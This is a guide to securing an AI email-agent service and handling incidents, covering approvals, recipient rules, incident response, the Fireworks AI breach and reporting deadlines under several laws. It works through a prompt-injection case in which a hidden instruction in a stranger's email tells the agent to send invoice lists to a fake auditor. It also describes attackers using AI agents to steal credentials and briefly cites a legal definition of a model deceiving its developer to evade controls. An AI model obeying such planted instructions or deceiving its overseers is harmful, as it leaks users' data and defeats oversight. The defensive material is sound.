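Some actions need a person's approval because nobody can undo them. For an email agent, these are sending a file to someone new, deleting mail permanently, paying a bill, and changing a forwarding rule or password. Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the action itself, showing the real recipient and file name. If the model writes the description, a hijacked agent can display "send the report to accounting" when the address belongs to an attacker. Each approval should cover only the exact action shown, so changing the recipient later requires a new approval.

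Limits on where an agent can send data work without anyone monitoring them. The hypothetical provider lets its agent send email only to addresses that the customer had written to before the task began or typed into the request. For any other address, the agent can only save a draft. The service compiles the list of known addresses before the agent reads any email, because otherwise an attacker could get onto the list by emailing the customer.

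Besides email, an agent can leak data through a calendar invitation, a link to a shared document, or the address of a web request, as EchoLeak did with an image. The provider blocks automatic loading of images in the agent's answers and lets the agent fetch only web addresses that the customer supplied or that a search returned before the agent opened any private data. These restrictions make the agent worse at some legitimate tasks, such as checking a supplier's website after reading an invoice. The provider can run that check in a separate session that receives only the supplier's name and has no access to the mailbox.

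### Action records and the switch

An ordinary log of tool calls can show that an agent sent an email, but not why. The model can't reliably explain this afterwards, so the service has to treat everything the agent read earlier in the task as a possible cause. Each action record therefore holds the agent's identity, the task, the permission used, any rule's decision, and the ID and origin of every item read before the action. At 500 bytes per record and a dozen records for each of the agent's million daily requests, the records take up 6 gigabytes a day, or about 1.1 terabytes over the provider's 180-day retention period. They don't need to contain the text the agent read, so they also work for customers with zero data retention.

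The last safeguard is the provider's switch for stopping one tool for all customers within ten minutes. It has to work in the software that carries out tool calls, and stop both tasks in progress and messages waiting to go out. If 5% of agent requests send mail, about 350 messages can leave in those ten minutes. Sending and reading should have separate switches, so that customers can still search and draft when sending is off.

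### A file for an unknown address

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. One message is from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to send the invoice list to an "auditor". The agent is allowed to read mail about invoices and open the list, so nothing stops it until it tries to send the file.

| Time | Action record | Content read before the action |
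|---|---|---|
| 10:02:04 | Task starts with the permissions for answering suppliers | The bookkeeper's request |
| 10:02:09 | Agent opens four messages; the third is from a new address | The request |
| 10:02:15 | Agent opens the invoice list | The request and four messages |
| 10:02:21 | Agent tries to send the list to an unknown address; the recipient rule refuses | The request, four messages and the list |

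The record from 10:02:21 shows the attack. The bookkeeper's request doesn't contain the auditor's address, so the software searches the items the agent read and finds the address only in the third message. It saves that message's ID and raises an alert, but the rule on recipients has already stopped the file from being sent.

If agents send mail in 50,000 requests a day and 2% of those involve a new address, the rule will refuse 1,000 messages a day, nearly all of them legitimate, so the software should alert staff only when the new address came from outside content and the agent tried to attach a file. Even then, some alerts will be false alarms. A real supplier may write, "Please send the statement to our new accountant," and the records will look just like those of an attack. Only the customer can tell the two apart, so the service shows her the third message and asks her to type the address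 herself if she wants the file to go there.

Meanwhile, staff search for the same address in other customers' action records. If the rule stopped every attempt, they can leave the email tool running and block the sender. If even one file was sent, the engineer on call turns off sending for everyone while the team finds out why.

The rule would not have helped if the attacker had taken over a real supplier's mailbox, because the bookkeeper had written to that address before. A limit on which files the agent may send without approval would still apply, but the agent could copy a few lines of the list into an ordinary reply. The provider can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the rows about the supplier it is answering.

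### What approvals cost

Customers soon stop reading approval requests if a provider asks them to approve every action. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts and said that constant prompts cause "approval fatigue", according to Penligent, which sells security software.

Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. A better test is how often people approve requests they should refuse. The invented provider can plant 50 such requests among its own employees' agent tasks over a month. If the employees approve 20 of them, requiring approval has stopped only 60% of the simulated attacks, and it may stop fewer among customers with less training.

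Approvals also take time. If each of the agent's million daily requests required three approvals of five seconds each, customers would spend about 4,200 hours a day on them. A bookkeeper with 40 tasks would see 120 prompts. If the provider asks only about irreversible actions, she might see two or three and have a reason to read them.

Making an action reversible is often better than asking for approval. The agent can move mail to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting it. The service can hold files for new recipients for half an hour after approval, which gives the bookkeeper time to reconsider and staff time to use the switch. The delay will annoy a bookkeeper with a deadline, so she should be able to release a file early by logging in again with her hardware key.

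Software can also make some of the decisions. Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its coding tool Claude Code, combines the probes on incoming content with the classifier on outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. It suits coding agents, which take too many small steps for a person to check. But it allows some harmful actions and blocks some legitimate ones, and a fixed rule on recipients is easier for an assessor to test. If the invented provider's agent took 100,000 outgoing actions a day and a classifier wrongly blocked one in a thousand, customers would have 100 blocked actions to sort out, which is manageable if each customer can see the reason and override it.

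A more thorough alternative is to set the plan before the agent reads any outside content. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, one model writes the steps from the customer's request alone. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside content. Ordinary software tracks where each fact came from and checks whether it may go to a given recipient. An email can then supply an invoice number but can't add a step to the plan. But customers often want an agent to act on what an email asks, as with the supplier's new accountant, and for those tasks the service still has to ask the customer.

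## Handling an incident from first alert to recovery

Suppose the rule on recipients fails for some customers, and three agents send their invoice lists to the false "auditor". The invented provider now has an incident, which its staff handle in nine steps:

1. Confirm the alert.
2. Set the severity.
3. Name a lead.
4. Preserve evidence.
5. Contain the attack.
6. Find its extent.
7. Remove the cause.
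8. Restore the service.
9. Review what happened.

Staff often work on several steps at once and go back to an earlier one when they learn something new. Two industry guides adapt this routine to AI. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) keeps NIST's usual order of work and adds advice on attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned agent memory. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, is meant for security staff who may know little about AI.

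### Confirming the alert and setting the severity

At 10:02 an alert shows that a rule blocked the bookkeeper's agent from sending a file to an address from a stranger's email. The engineer on duty searches other customers' action records for the same address. By 10:08 she has found three lists that went out to it between 9:40 and 9:58.

She doesn't rerun the prompts, because a model may behave differently the second time. The records of what the agents did are better evidence.

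Most alerts take longer to settle. The provider gives the person on duty 15 minutes to find an innocent explanation, such as a customer's product launch or one of its own tests, and check it with someone who would know. If nobody can confirm one in that time, staff treat the alert as real. Without this rule, they can easily repeat METR's mistake and explain away a real theft.

The severity then decides who gets out of bed. The levels and times below are illustrative.

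| Level | When it applies | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker controls machines that serve customers, or has a method that could reach many customers' text or mail | Lead named within 10 minutes at any hour; chief executive told within an hour |
| 2 | An attack is under way against a few customers or one internal system | Lead named within 30 minutes at any hour |
| 3 | A thief has one customer's key, with no sign of more | Engineer on duty switches off the key within 15 minutes |
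| 4 | An attempt failed | Review on the next working day |

Severity depends on how many people an incident could affect, more than on how many it has affected so far. This incident is level 1 rather than level 2 because, although only three lists were stolen, the same email could work on any customer's agent. Likewise, a single stolen key may belong to a gateway that serves thousands of people. When staff are unsure, they should pick the higher level and lower it later. This will sometimes wake people unnecessarily, which they will tolerate once a month but not every night.

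### Who leads and who may switch the service off

The incident lead decides what to do and does none of the technical work. In small teams the best engineer tends to do both jobs, and then nobody notices that a supplier hasn't called back. A second person writes down each decision with its time and reason. The lead hands over after eight hours, because a serious investigation can last for weeks.

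OWASP's guide recommends that the response team include people who understand the models. A network specialist can't tell whether an earlier version of the model would have obeyed a hidden instruction, or whether adding a line to the system prompt would stop the model from obeying it.

The provider also has to settle in advance who may turn things off:

- **The engineer on duty** may switch off any key, account, tool or supplier's access without asking.
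- **The lead** may change filters, return to an earlier model version or move traffic to another host.
- **Either of them** may stop the whole service, but the engineer tries to reach the lead for five minutes first.

Turning something back on requires two people. Staff are more likely to act quickly if they know that shutting something down by mistake, in good faith, won't count against them. Such mistakes still affect users, since ten minutes without service at 116 requests a second means about 70,000 failed requests.

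None of this works at 3 a.m. unless someone is awake. One seat takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. An employee who is away for seven weeks a year on holiday, sick or in training works 1,800 hours, and the seat needs 8,736:

8,736 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 4.9 people.

Half-hour handovers three times a day raise the number of people needed to about 5.2, so a team of five will have gaps even before anyone resigns. One person also can't run a level 1 incident, so the provider keeps a second engineer on call at home. With six people in the rota, each is on call one week in six.

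A small provider that pays an outside firm to watch alerts overnight should let that firm switch off keys and tools, because otherwise the firm can only try to wake someone who can. AI can also do part of the work. Hugging Face detected and analysed its July intrusion largely with its own AI. A provider that plans to do the same should keep access to another company's model in case it has to switch off its own during an incident.

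### Preserving evidence

Revoking a key destroys no evidence, so staff should not delay it to make copies. Switching off a machine erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and stolen keys, so staff first disconnect the machine from the network and then copy its memory and disk while it is still running.

Many AI services automatically return rented accelerators to the cloud company when traffic falls. Stopping a tool reduces traffic, so it can trigger this removal. The provider therefore turns off automatic removal for any group of machines under investigation. It also suspends the 30-day deletion of text for the affected accounts and asks customers with zero data retention to save what they have.

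An agent's behaviour depends on more than the model. CoSAI's framework recommends recording prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to the agent's memory. The provider also saves the standing instructions, filter settings and tool permissions in force during the incident, because an engineer may change all three within the hour while trying to stop the attack.

### Containment

At 10:09 the engineer turns off the agents' email tool for all customers. By 10:13 the tool has stopped everywhere, and unsent messages stay in the queue.

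Other incidents need other measures.

| Measure | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys in bulk | An intruder may have seen keys as requests arrived | Customers' programs stop until someone installs new keys |
| Stop one tool | Agents are sending, deleting or paying on an attacker's orders | Customers lose that function |
| Tighten a filter | Many accounts are sending similar harmful requests | The service refuses more harmless requests |
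| Return to an earlier model version | A new version leaks data or obeys instructions that the old one ignored | Old weaknesses come back, and answers change |
| Move traffic to another host | An intruder is inside the current host's systems | Another company receives customers' text |
| Cut off a supplier | The supplier has an intruder | Features that rely on the supplier stop |

A script can revoke the keys of 50,000 accounts in minutes, but if one customer in 20 then calls for ten minutes of help, the support desk will have more than 400 hours of calls. The provider should first revoke the keys the intruder could have seen and those with the highest spending caps.

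Tightening a filter for all traffic causes a similar problem. If it raised the rate of false flags from 0.1% to 0.5%, the provider would have 50,000 false flags a day instead of 10,000. A narrow rule, such as blocking any message that contains the auditor's address, does much less damage. Each emergency rule also needs an expiry date, because engineers are reluctant to remove a filter when nobody remembers why it is there.

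An earlier model version can be easier to attack than the current one, as it was in Anthropic's harder coding test. The provider keeps each old version with the instructions and filters it ran with, because nobody will have tested an old model with new instructions.

To move to another host, the provider needs a signed contract, enough reserved capacity and a recent test in place beforehand. Another host can serve the published base model immediately, but it can serve the provider's fine-tuned version only if the provider hands over those weights. Customers with zero data retention need a host that offers the same terms.

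### Finding the extent and removing the cause

Staff compare the records of the bookkeeper's agent, which was safe, with those of three other agents that were not. They find that the three ran on a software release that engineers had installed on a tenth of the machines at 8:00. That release compiled the list of known addresses after the agent had read the mail, so every sender counted as known.

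From this, staff also know where to look for other victims. If agents send 50,000 emails a day at an even pace, they sent about 4,600 between 8:00 and 10:13. About 460 of those went through the new release, and perhaps a dozen of the 460 went to new addresses, few enough for one person to check by noon. If staff had searched only for the auditor's address, they would have missed any second attacker who used the same fault.

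The search should cover everything a stolen credential could open, because logs may be incomplete and the thief may not have used all of that access yet. At an AI service, the search quickly extends to other companies' secrets. If the scanner misses 1,000 credentials a day, as assumed earlier, an intruder who copied one day's traces would have 1,000 working passwords and keys for systems the provider doesn't control. The provider can only tell the customers and ask whoever issued the credentials to revoke them.

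To remove the cause, engineers return the machines to the previous release. The text that carried the attack is still in customers' mailboxes, and an agent may have copied the instruction into its long-term memory or a saved summary. Staff mark the message so that agents skip it, and delete any memory an agent wrote after reading it. If an intruder could have changed the model's weights, engineers load a copy with a verified fingerprint. A verified copy isn't enough if someone tampered with the training data, so the provider then has to go back to a model trained before the tampering.

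### Restoring the service and reviewing the incident

Before turning the tool back on, staff send the malicious email to a test account. How many times they need to repeat this depends on what they fixed. The recipient rule is ordinary software that gives the same result every time, so a few attempts are enough. A retrained filter or a new standing instruction would need far more attempts, about 3,000 for a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs.

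Responders restore sending for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and someone checks refused and completed sends at each stage. Held messages go out last, after the software rechecks their recipients.

The team holds the review within a week, while people still remember what they were thinking. They use the times in the log to work out what would have made each step faster. In this case, a single automated test of the new release would have prevented the incident, so the team turns the malicious email into that test. They give each recommended change a responsible person and a date.

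### The Fireworks AI case, October and November 2026

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders entered its systems twice in October, and Uber, Cursor and Notion each later traced a theft of their data to Fireworks.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, fully summarises what Fireworks announced on 9 November. Cursor published its *Security notice* on the day it found the tampered extension, and a fuller account, *An update on our recent security incident*, two weeks later. Notion (2026) gave a dated list of its own steps. Uber gave its account in a notice to state authorities, which Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) summarises.

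| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone using its internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs |
| 7 October | An intruder uses stolen credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and tells Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder reached personal information |
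| 23–24 October | Attackers breach a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines, then reach those machines and run their own workload |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion in the evening that intruders reached a small set of data, which turns out to be test data |
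| 3 November | By morning, Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have reached customers' data too |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set of affected data |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers, and Fireworks announces wider losses |
| 10 November | Uber dates its notice to the people affected |

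The theft from Cursor involved the most steps. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area for sharing data. An attacker got that key from Fireworks and used it to copy coding-agent traces, most from 2025. Cursor had permission to use these traces for training, but a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials gave the attacker access to some of the online tools Cursor's staff use, which held archived source code, support emails and more credentials. The attacker used one of the newly found credentials to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace's cache with a malicious copy.

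At most 5,000 users received that copy, which tried to open a permanent back door on their computers. The storage key gave read-only access, and fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials in the traces, so a severity level based on those two facts alone would have been far too low.

At Uber, the intruder read images of driver's licences in a cloud storage account that Uber had set up for Fireworks to work in. The breach affected 149,346 people, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026). Notion lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. It had sent them to Fireworks to sort by topic, for a feature that shows customers how they use AI.

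### Which decisions limited the harm

Several of the most useful decisions were made before October. Uber had kept the supplier's storage separate, so the stolen credentials gave access to nothing else at Uber. Cursor ships its app from a separate code system, which the attacker never reached. Most of Notion's transcripts weren't labeled with their author or workspace, and they didn't include tool call results. Fireworks doesn't store prompts and answers from its ordinary model service by default, and it has found no sign that the intruders got any.

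Cursor's staff also disabled far more internal and product services than they had evidence were compromised. This interrupted some features, and staff restored each service after a review. Shutting down so much was sensible because the attacker kept finding new credentials, and each system left running was another place to look for them. Staff also replaced every credential in use across the company's internal systems, starting with the riskiest. Cursor sent customers lists of the exact keys to replace and asked the issuing companies to revoke them.

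Luck also helped, because the back door failed on most machines due to mistakes in the malicious code and missing administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's login key, and uninstalling it wasn't always enough to clean a computer.

Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. Its later measures included blocking attackers from creating new credentials, which matters because an intruder who can still create keys can replace the ones they lose. It also temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for customers.

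Notion disconnected overnight because of a warning about test data. The next day it deleted everything at Fireworks, which was riskier. The deletion stopped any further theft, but two days later Notion learned that customers' data might be involved and had to rely on Fireworks for a copy of what the intruders had reached. It is safer to revoke access, save a copy somewhere the supplier can't reach, and then delete.

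### What came late

The first delay may have done the most harm. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Fireworks could have asked every customer on 6 October to suspend any access they had given it. Many would have done so unnecessarily, but the request might have prevented the theft of nearly 150,000 people's licence details from Uber. When a supplier knows that an intruder has its internal credentials, it should warn its customers without waiting to learn whose data was stolen.

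According to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*, Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage, but its monitoring raised no alert because the credentials were valid. The institute recommends monitoring the amount, time and place of access. Someone should notice if a supplier that normally opens a few hundred images an hour from one network copies a hundred thousand from another.

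Fireworks' estimate of the damage also grew for a month. In its first bulletin, the company reported access to customers' stored secrets but no evidence that anyone had reached datasets or models. By 9 November it had found that the same early-October intruder had also affected account and billing information, along with datasets and unfinished model weights for some customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who put the second breach at tens of thousands of files. First estimates are often too low because investigators can report only what they have already found, so a bulletin should also list what they haven't yet checked.

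Cursor's first notice had the same weakness on a smaller scale. It named one tampered version of the extension, and the later account added a second.

The marketplace served the malicious copy of the extension for 11 hours, although the original source, Open VSX, never contained it. Software that compared the cached files with the source every ten minutes could have caught the difference. If 5,000 people downloaded the malicious copy at an even rate, about 75 would have received it in the first ten minutes.

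Cursor seems to have known about the intruder by then. Its account places the discovery before the tampered extension but gives no date for it. If that order is right, the attacker used a credential that Cursor had not yet replaced. Credentials that can publish software to customers should be among the first replaced.

### What remains unknown

Nobody has shown that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. David compared the public statements and found none that confirms it. The theft from Uber on 7 October is consistent with the first intrusion. Cursor hasn't said when the attacker obtained its key or copied the traces, so either intrusion could be the source. Notion heard from Fireworks only after the second intrusion, but that doesn't establish when Notion's data was taken.

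Different attackers may also have carried out the two intrusions. Fireworks links the first to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, but hasn't said who carried out the second. It also hasn't explained how its internal credentials were first stolen. If that weakness was still open on 24 October, the second intrusion was partly due to Fireworks's failure to remove the cause of the first, but if the cloud company's breach was unrelated, Fireworks was unlucky to be using that company.

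In *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, Stan (2026) also asks why a company that runs AI models had the licence data at all, which Uber hasn't explained. A model may have been reading the text in the images, in which case Uber could have deleted each image once the model had read it.

### How much containment should be automatic?

The delays in the Fireworks case lasted days, but some attacks take only hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one that Mandiant investigated. An attacker, probably seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a team of AI agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own errors and changing internet addresses without a human operator. Their traffic looked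 legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

Google's report for April to June says the company had not seen a fully autonomous attack against a real target. The fully automated intrusion at Hugging Face happened in July. Providers should plan for attacks that continue without the pauses a human attacker needs to sleep or read error messages.

Suppose such an attack takes 3,600 credentials in six hours, or ten a minute.

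| Who stops it | Minutes after the theft starts | Credentials lost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 10 |
| A person on duty | 15 | 150 |
| A person woken at home | 45 | 450 |
| The morning shift | 360 or more | 3,600 |

Responding in fifteen minutes is still far better than responding in six hours, so a provider with nobody on duty at night gains more from staffing the night shift, or paying someone else to cover it, than from making a good day team faster. But 150 stolen credentials could give an attacker access to 150 other systems, and a person can't respond in one minute, so some measures have to be automatic.

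Which ones depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that software prevents by acting before a person could, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automatic action is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

The amounts below are illustrative.

| Automatic action | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Alert must be real at least |
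|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one employee's login | $200 | $20,000 | 1% of the time |
| Cut off one supplier's key | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9% |
| Stop agents from sending email | $30,000 | $50,000 | 38% |
| Stop the whole service | $200,000 | $100,000 | 67% |

Software should suspend logins on fairly weak evidence, but a person should decide whether to stop the whole service. If the software wrongly stopped the service for 15 minutes once a week, customers would lose 13 hours of service a year. A promise of 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

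WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, had an incident that suits automatic containment. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (WorkOS, 2026) describes an intruder who used an AI-assisted attack framework to get into an internal sales tool containing business contacts and summaries of customer conversations. WorkOS disabled outside access to the tool. It found no effect on the services its customers use, so cutting off access because of a false alarm would mainly have inconvenienced its own salespeople. WorkOS doesn't say when the intruder got in or how long it took to close the tool, so the case can't show how much a faster response would have helped.

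The hypothetical provider lets software suspend staff logins, cut off suppliers' keys and close internal tools to outside connections. A person on duty must confirm or reverse each action within 15 minutes. Stopping email for all customers requires stronger evidence, such as two files already sent to the same unknown address.

Attackers can also abuse automatic shutdowns. If three suspicious emails were enough to switch off the email tool for everyone, an attacker could disrupt the service every day by sending three emails. The provider therefore counts only attacks that got past the recipient rule, and after two automatic shutdowns in a day, a person has to decide whether to shut the tool down a third time.

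## Reporting incidents to customers and authorities

While engineers contain an incident, somebody else should work out whom to tell and by when. The invented provider gives this job to a reporting lead, who works alongside the incident lead and has no technical duties. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, part of the EU's 2022 directive on network security, likewise says governments should make sure that reporting doesn't draw staff away from handling the incident.

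The reporting lead first identifies the kind of event, because one theft can be both a data breach and a cyberattack and need a report for each. The lead then establishes whose data or safety is at stake and where those people live.

A provider's reporting duty under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The bookkeeper's firm is the controller of her mail and the provider is its processor, but the provider is the controller of her billing details. GDPR Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, gives a controller 72 hours to report. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but has no deadline in hours.

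Finally, the lead works out when each reporting deadline started. EU privacy regulators count from when a controller is reasonably certain of a breach, and they treat a customer as certain once its processor has told it. New York's deadline will run from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under the AI Act, the deadline can start running when a customer notices a serious incident, even if the provider hasn't heard yet, so contracts should require customers to tell the provider at once. The lead records when the alert came in, when it was confirmed and when each later discovery was made, and calculates deadlines from the earliest of these times that a regulator could reasonably choose. Deadlines set in hours include nights and weekends.

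### Four meanings of "incident"

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, given in Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, covers the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised access to it. A breach can therefore happen without an attacker, for example when an engineer accidentally deletes a customer's only copy of its mail.

NIS2 covers incidents at companies in listed sectors, including cloud computing, but generally leaves out small firms. A hosting provider probably counts as a cloud company because it rents out shared computing on demand. Under the directive, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. A 2024 Commission regulation adds thresholds for cloud companies. A complete outage of more than 30 minutes is significant, and so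 is a suspected attack that compromises the confidentiality of the service's data.

Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" occurs when a high-risk system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) reports wide industry criticism of these terms as vague. The European Commission has published draft guidance with practical examples.

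California and New York use the narrowest definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as help with a weapon
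- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The table applies the four definitions to the same events.

| Event | Data breach (GDPR) | Significant incident (NIS2) | Serious incident (AI Act) | Critical safety incident (California, New York) |
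|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents send three invoice lists to a false auditor | Yes, if the lists name people | Probably | No, because an email agent isn't high-risk | No |
| An engineer deletes customers' mail by mistake | Yes | Depends on the damage | No | No |
| The whole service is down for three hours | Perhaps, if people can't reach data they need | Yes | No | No |
| A faulty update makes a hiring tool reject women | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
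| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably | No | No |

The last row is surprising, since weight theft is one of the main dangers these two states' laws address. A foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's whole model, and the developer would not have to report the incident to either state until someone was hurt. The EU's code of practice is stricter because it makes the copying of weights reportable in itself.

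### Deadlines in seven texts

| Text and status | Report to | First deadline | Follow-up | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Missing facts in phases | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| NIS2, in force through national laws | National incident response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | Final report a month after the notification | At least €10 million or 2% for "essential" companies, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
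| AI Act Article 73, no practical effect before 2 December 2027 | Market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Complete report, investigation and correction | National rules; €15 million or 3% where the AI Office supervises |
| EU code for general-purpose models, voluntary | AI Office | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Update every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | None under the code; the AI Act's own reporting duty carries up to €15 million or 3% |
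| SB 53, in force | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Amended report, optional | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Amended report, optional | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China's incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025 | Provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours; 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure | Summary within 30 days of the end of the work | Fines under other laws, up to RMB 10 million in the gravest cases |

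Under the GDPR, a controller does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk to the authority. If the risk is high, the controller must tell the people affected as well as the authority. The controller must also record every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, kept that date but postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the article does not yet apply to any system. Under the amendment, some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when one company makes both the model and the system built on it.

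Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authority before it investigates an incident in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. An engineer could break this rule by retraining a faulty filter to see whether the fault goes away. She should tell the authority before she changes anything, even if staff have already saved copies as evidence.

The source used here for the EU code's deadlines is *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Under the AI Act itself, a developer that hasn't signed the code must still report serious incidents without undue delay.

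New York will give frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows, although the two states define an incident in the same words. Under the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe one has. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require every frontier developer to report, but apply penalties only to large ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November. Illinois has also passed a frontier law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*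 (2026).

China's four-hour reporting deadline applies to incidents graded "relatively major" or higher. These include leaks of more than a million people's personal information and incidents causing direct losses above RMB 5 million (about $700,000). A company that can't establish the cause in time may send the basic facts first and add the rest later.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, and creating one entry point for reports under several laws. White & Case described the changes to the GDPR and NIS2 as still under negotiation in summer 2026, so a provider should plan for 72 hours.

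### One theft on a single clock

Suppose the invented provider has launched its email agent in China and hosts an unpublished one-terabyte model for an American developer that has signed the EU's code. The provider has an office in Ireland and is large enough for NIS2 to apply.

At 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, staff confirm that an intruder has read 30 days of stored prompts from 4,000 accounts. Of the accounts, 2,400 are in the EU, 1,000 in California and 600 in China. The comparison of outgoing data with billed text also shows that 45 gigabytes of the hosted model, 4.5% of the file, left on Sunday. The provider tells its customers and the model's developer by noon.

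| Time | What is due | Facts probably still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, at once | Provider tells the 4,000 customers and the model's developer | Which messages the intruder read, and whether he still has access |
| Hour 4, Monday 13:00 | Provider reports to the Chinese authority, if the incident is relatively major | How many people the Chinese customers' prompts name |
| Hour 24, Tuesday 9:00 | Provider sends the NIS2 early warning | How the intruder got in |
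| Hour 72, Thursday 9:00 | Provider sends the NIS2 notification, and a GDPR report if he also reached billing details | How many people are affected in total |
| Hour 75, Thursday noon | EU customers send their own GDPR reports | Which people face a high risk |
| Day 5, Saturday 12 December | Developer reports the copied weights to the AI Office | Whether earlier, slower transfers took more of the model |
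| Day 15, 22 December | Nothing under SB 53, unless someone has died or been injured | What the thief will do with the weights |
| Day 30, 6 January | Letters go to Californians whose data the state's breach law covers | Whether the list of names is complete |
| 9 and 10 January | Developer's four-week update to the AI Office; provider's final NIS2 report | Perhaps who did it |
| After the work ends | Summary to the Chinese authority within 30 days; developer's final report within 60 | |

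The first and hardest decision is whether to report the leak in China. The Chinese threshold is a million people, and the provider knows only that 600 accounts are involved. The leak reaches the threshold if each account's mail names 1,667 people on average, and nobody can count them by 13:00. The provider reports anyway, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than a missing one. The report describes the event and contains no customer's text. China's personal information law separately requires prompt notice to the authority responsible for personal data, so the provider's Chinese lawyer has to be reachable on the first day.

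The NIS2 early warning is comparatively easy to prepare because the company needs to report little more than whether it suspects an attack and whether the effects could cross borders. The response team that receives the warning should reply within 24 hours if it can, and will give practical advice on request.

Because the provider has an Irish office, it has to file only one report by Thursday morning for a breach of its own billing records. EU privacy regulators expect a controller with no office in the EU to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, so without the Irish office the provider could have up to 27 reports to file.

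The developer should report the loss of 4.5% of a model, even though nobody can run that fraction. Staff have checked only one day's transfers so far, and a thief may have been taking smaller pieces for weeks.

California's general breach law, which is separate from SB 53, covers data such as a name together with a driver's licence number, or an email address with its password. Most of the data in this theft belongs to the provider's customers, so the provider must notify those customers immediately, and they must write to the people affected. A customer that writes to more than 500 Californians must also send a copy to the state's attorney general within 15 days.

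If the theft happened a month later, the RAISE Act would be in force, but New York would not get a report either, because nobody was hurt.

### What to put in a customer notice

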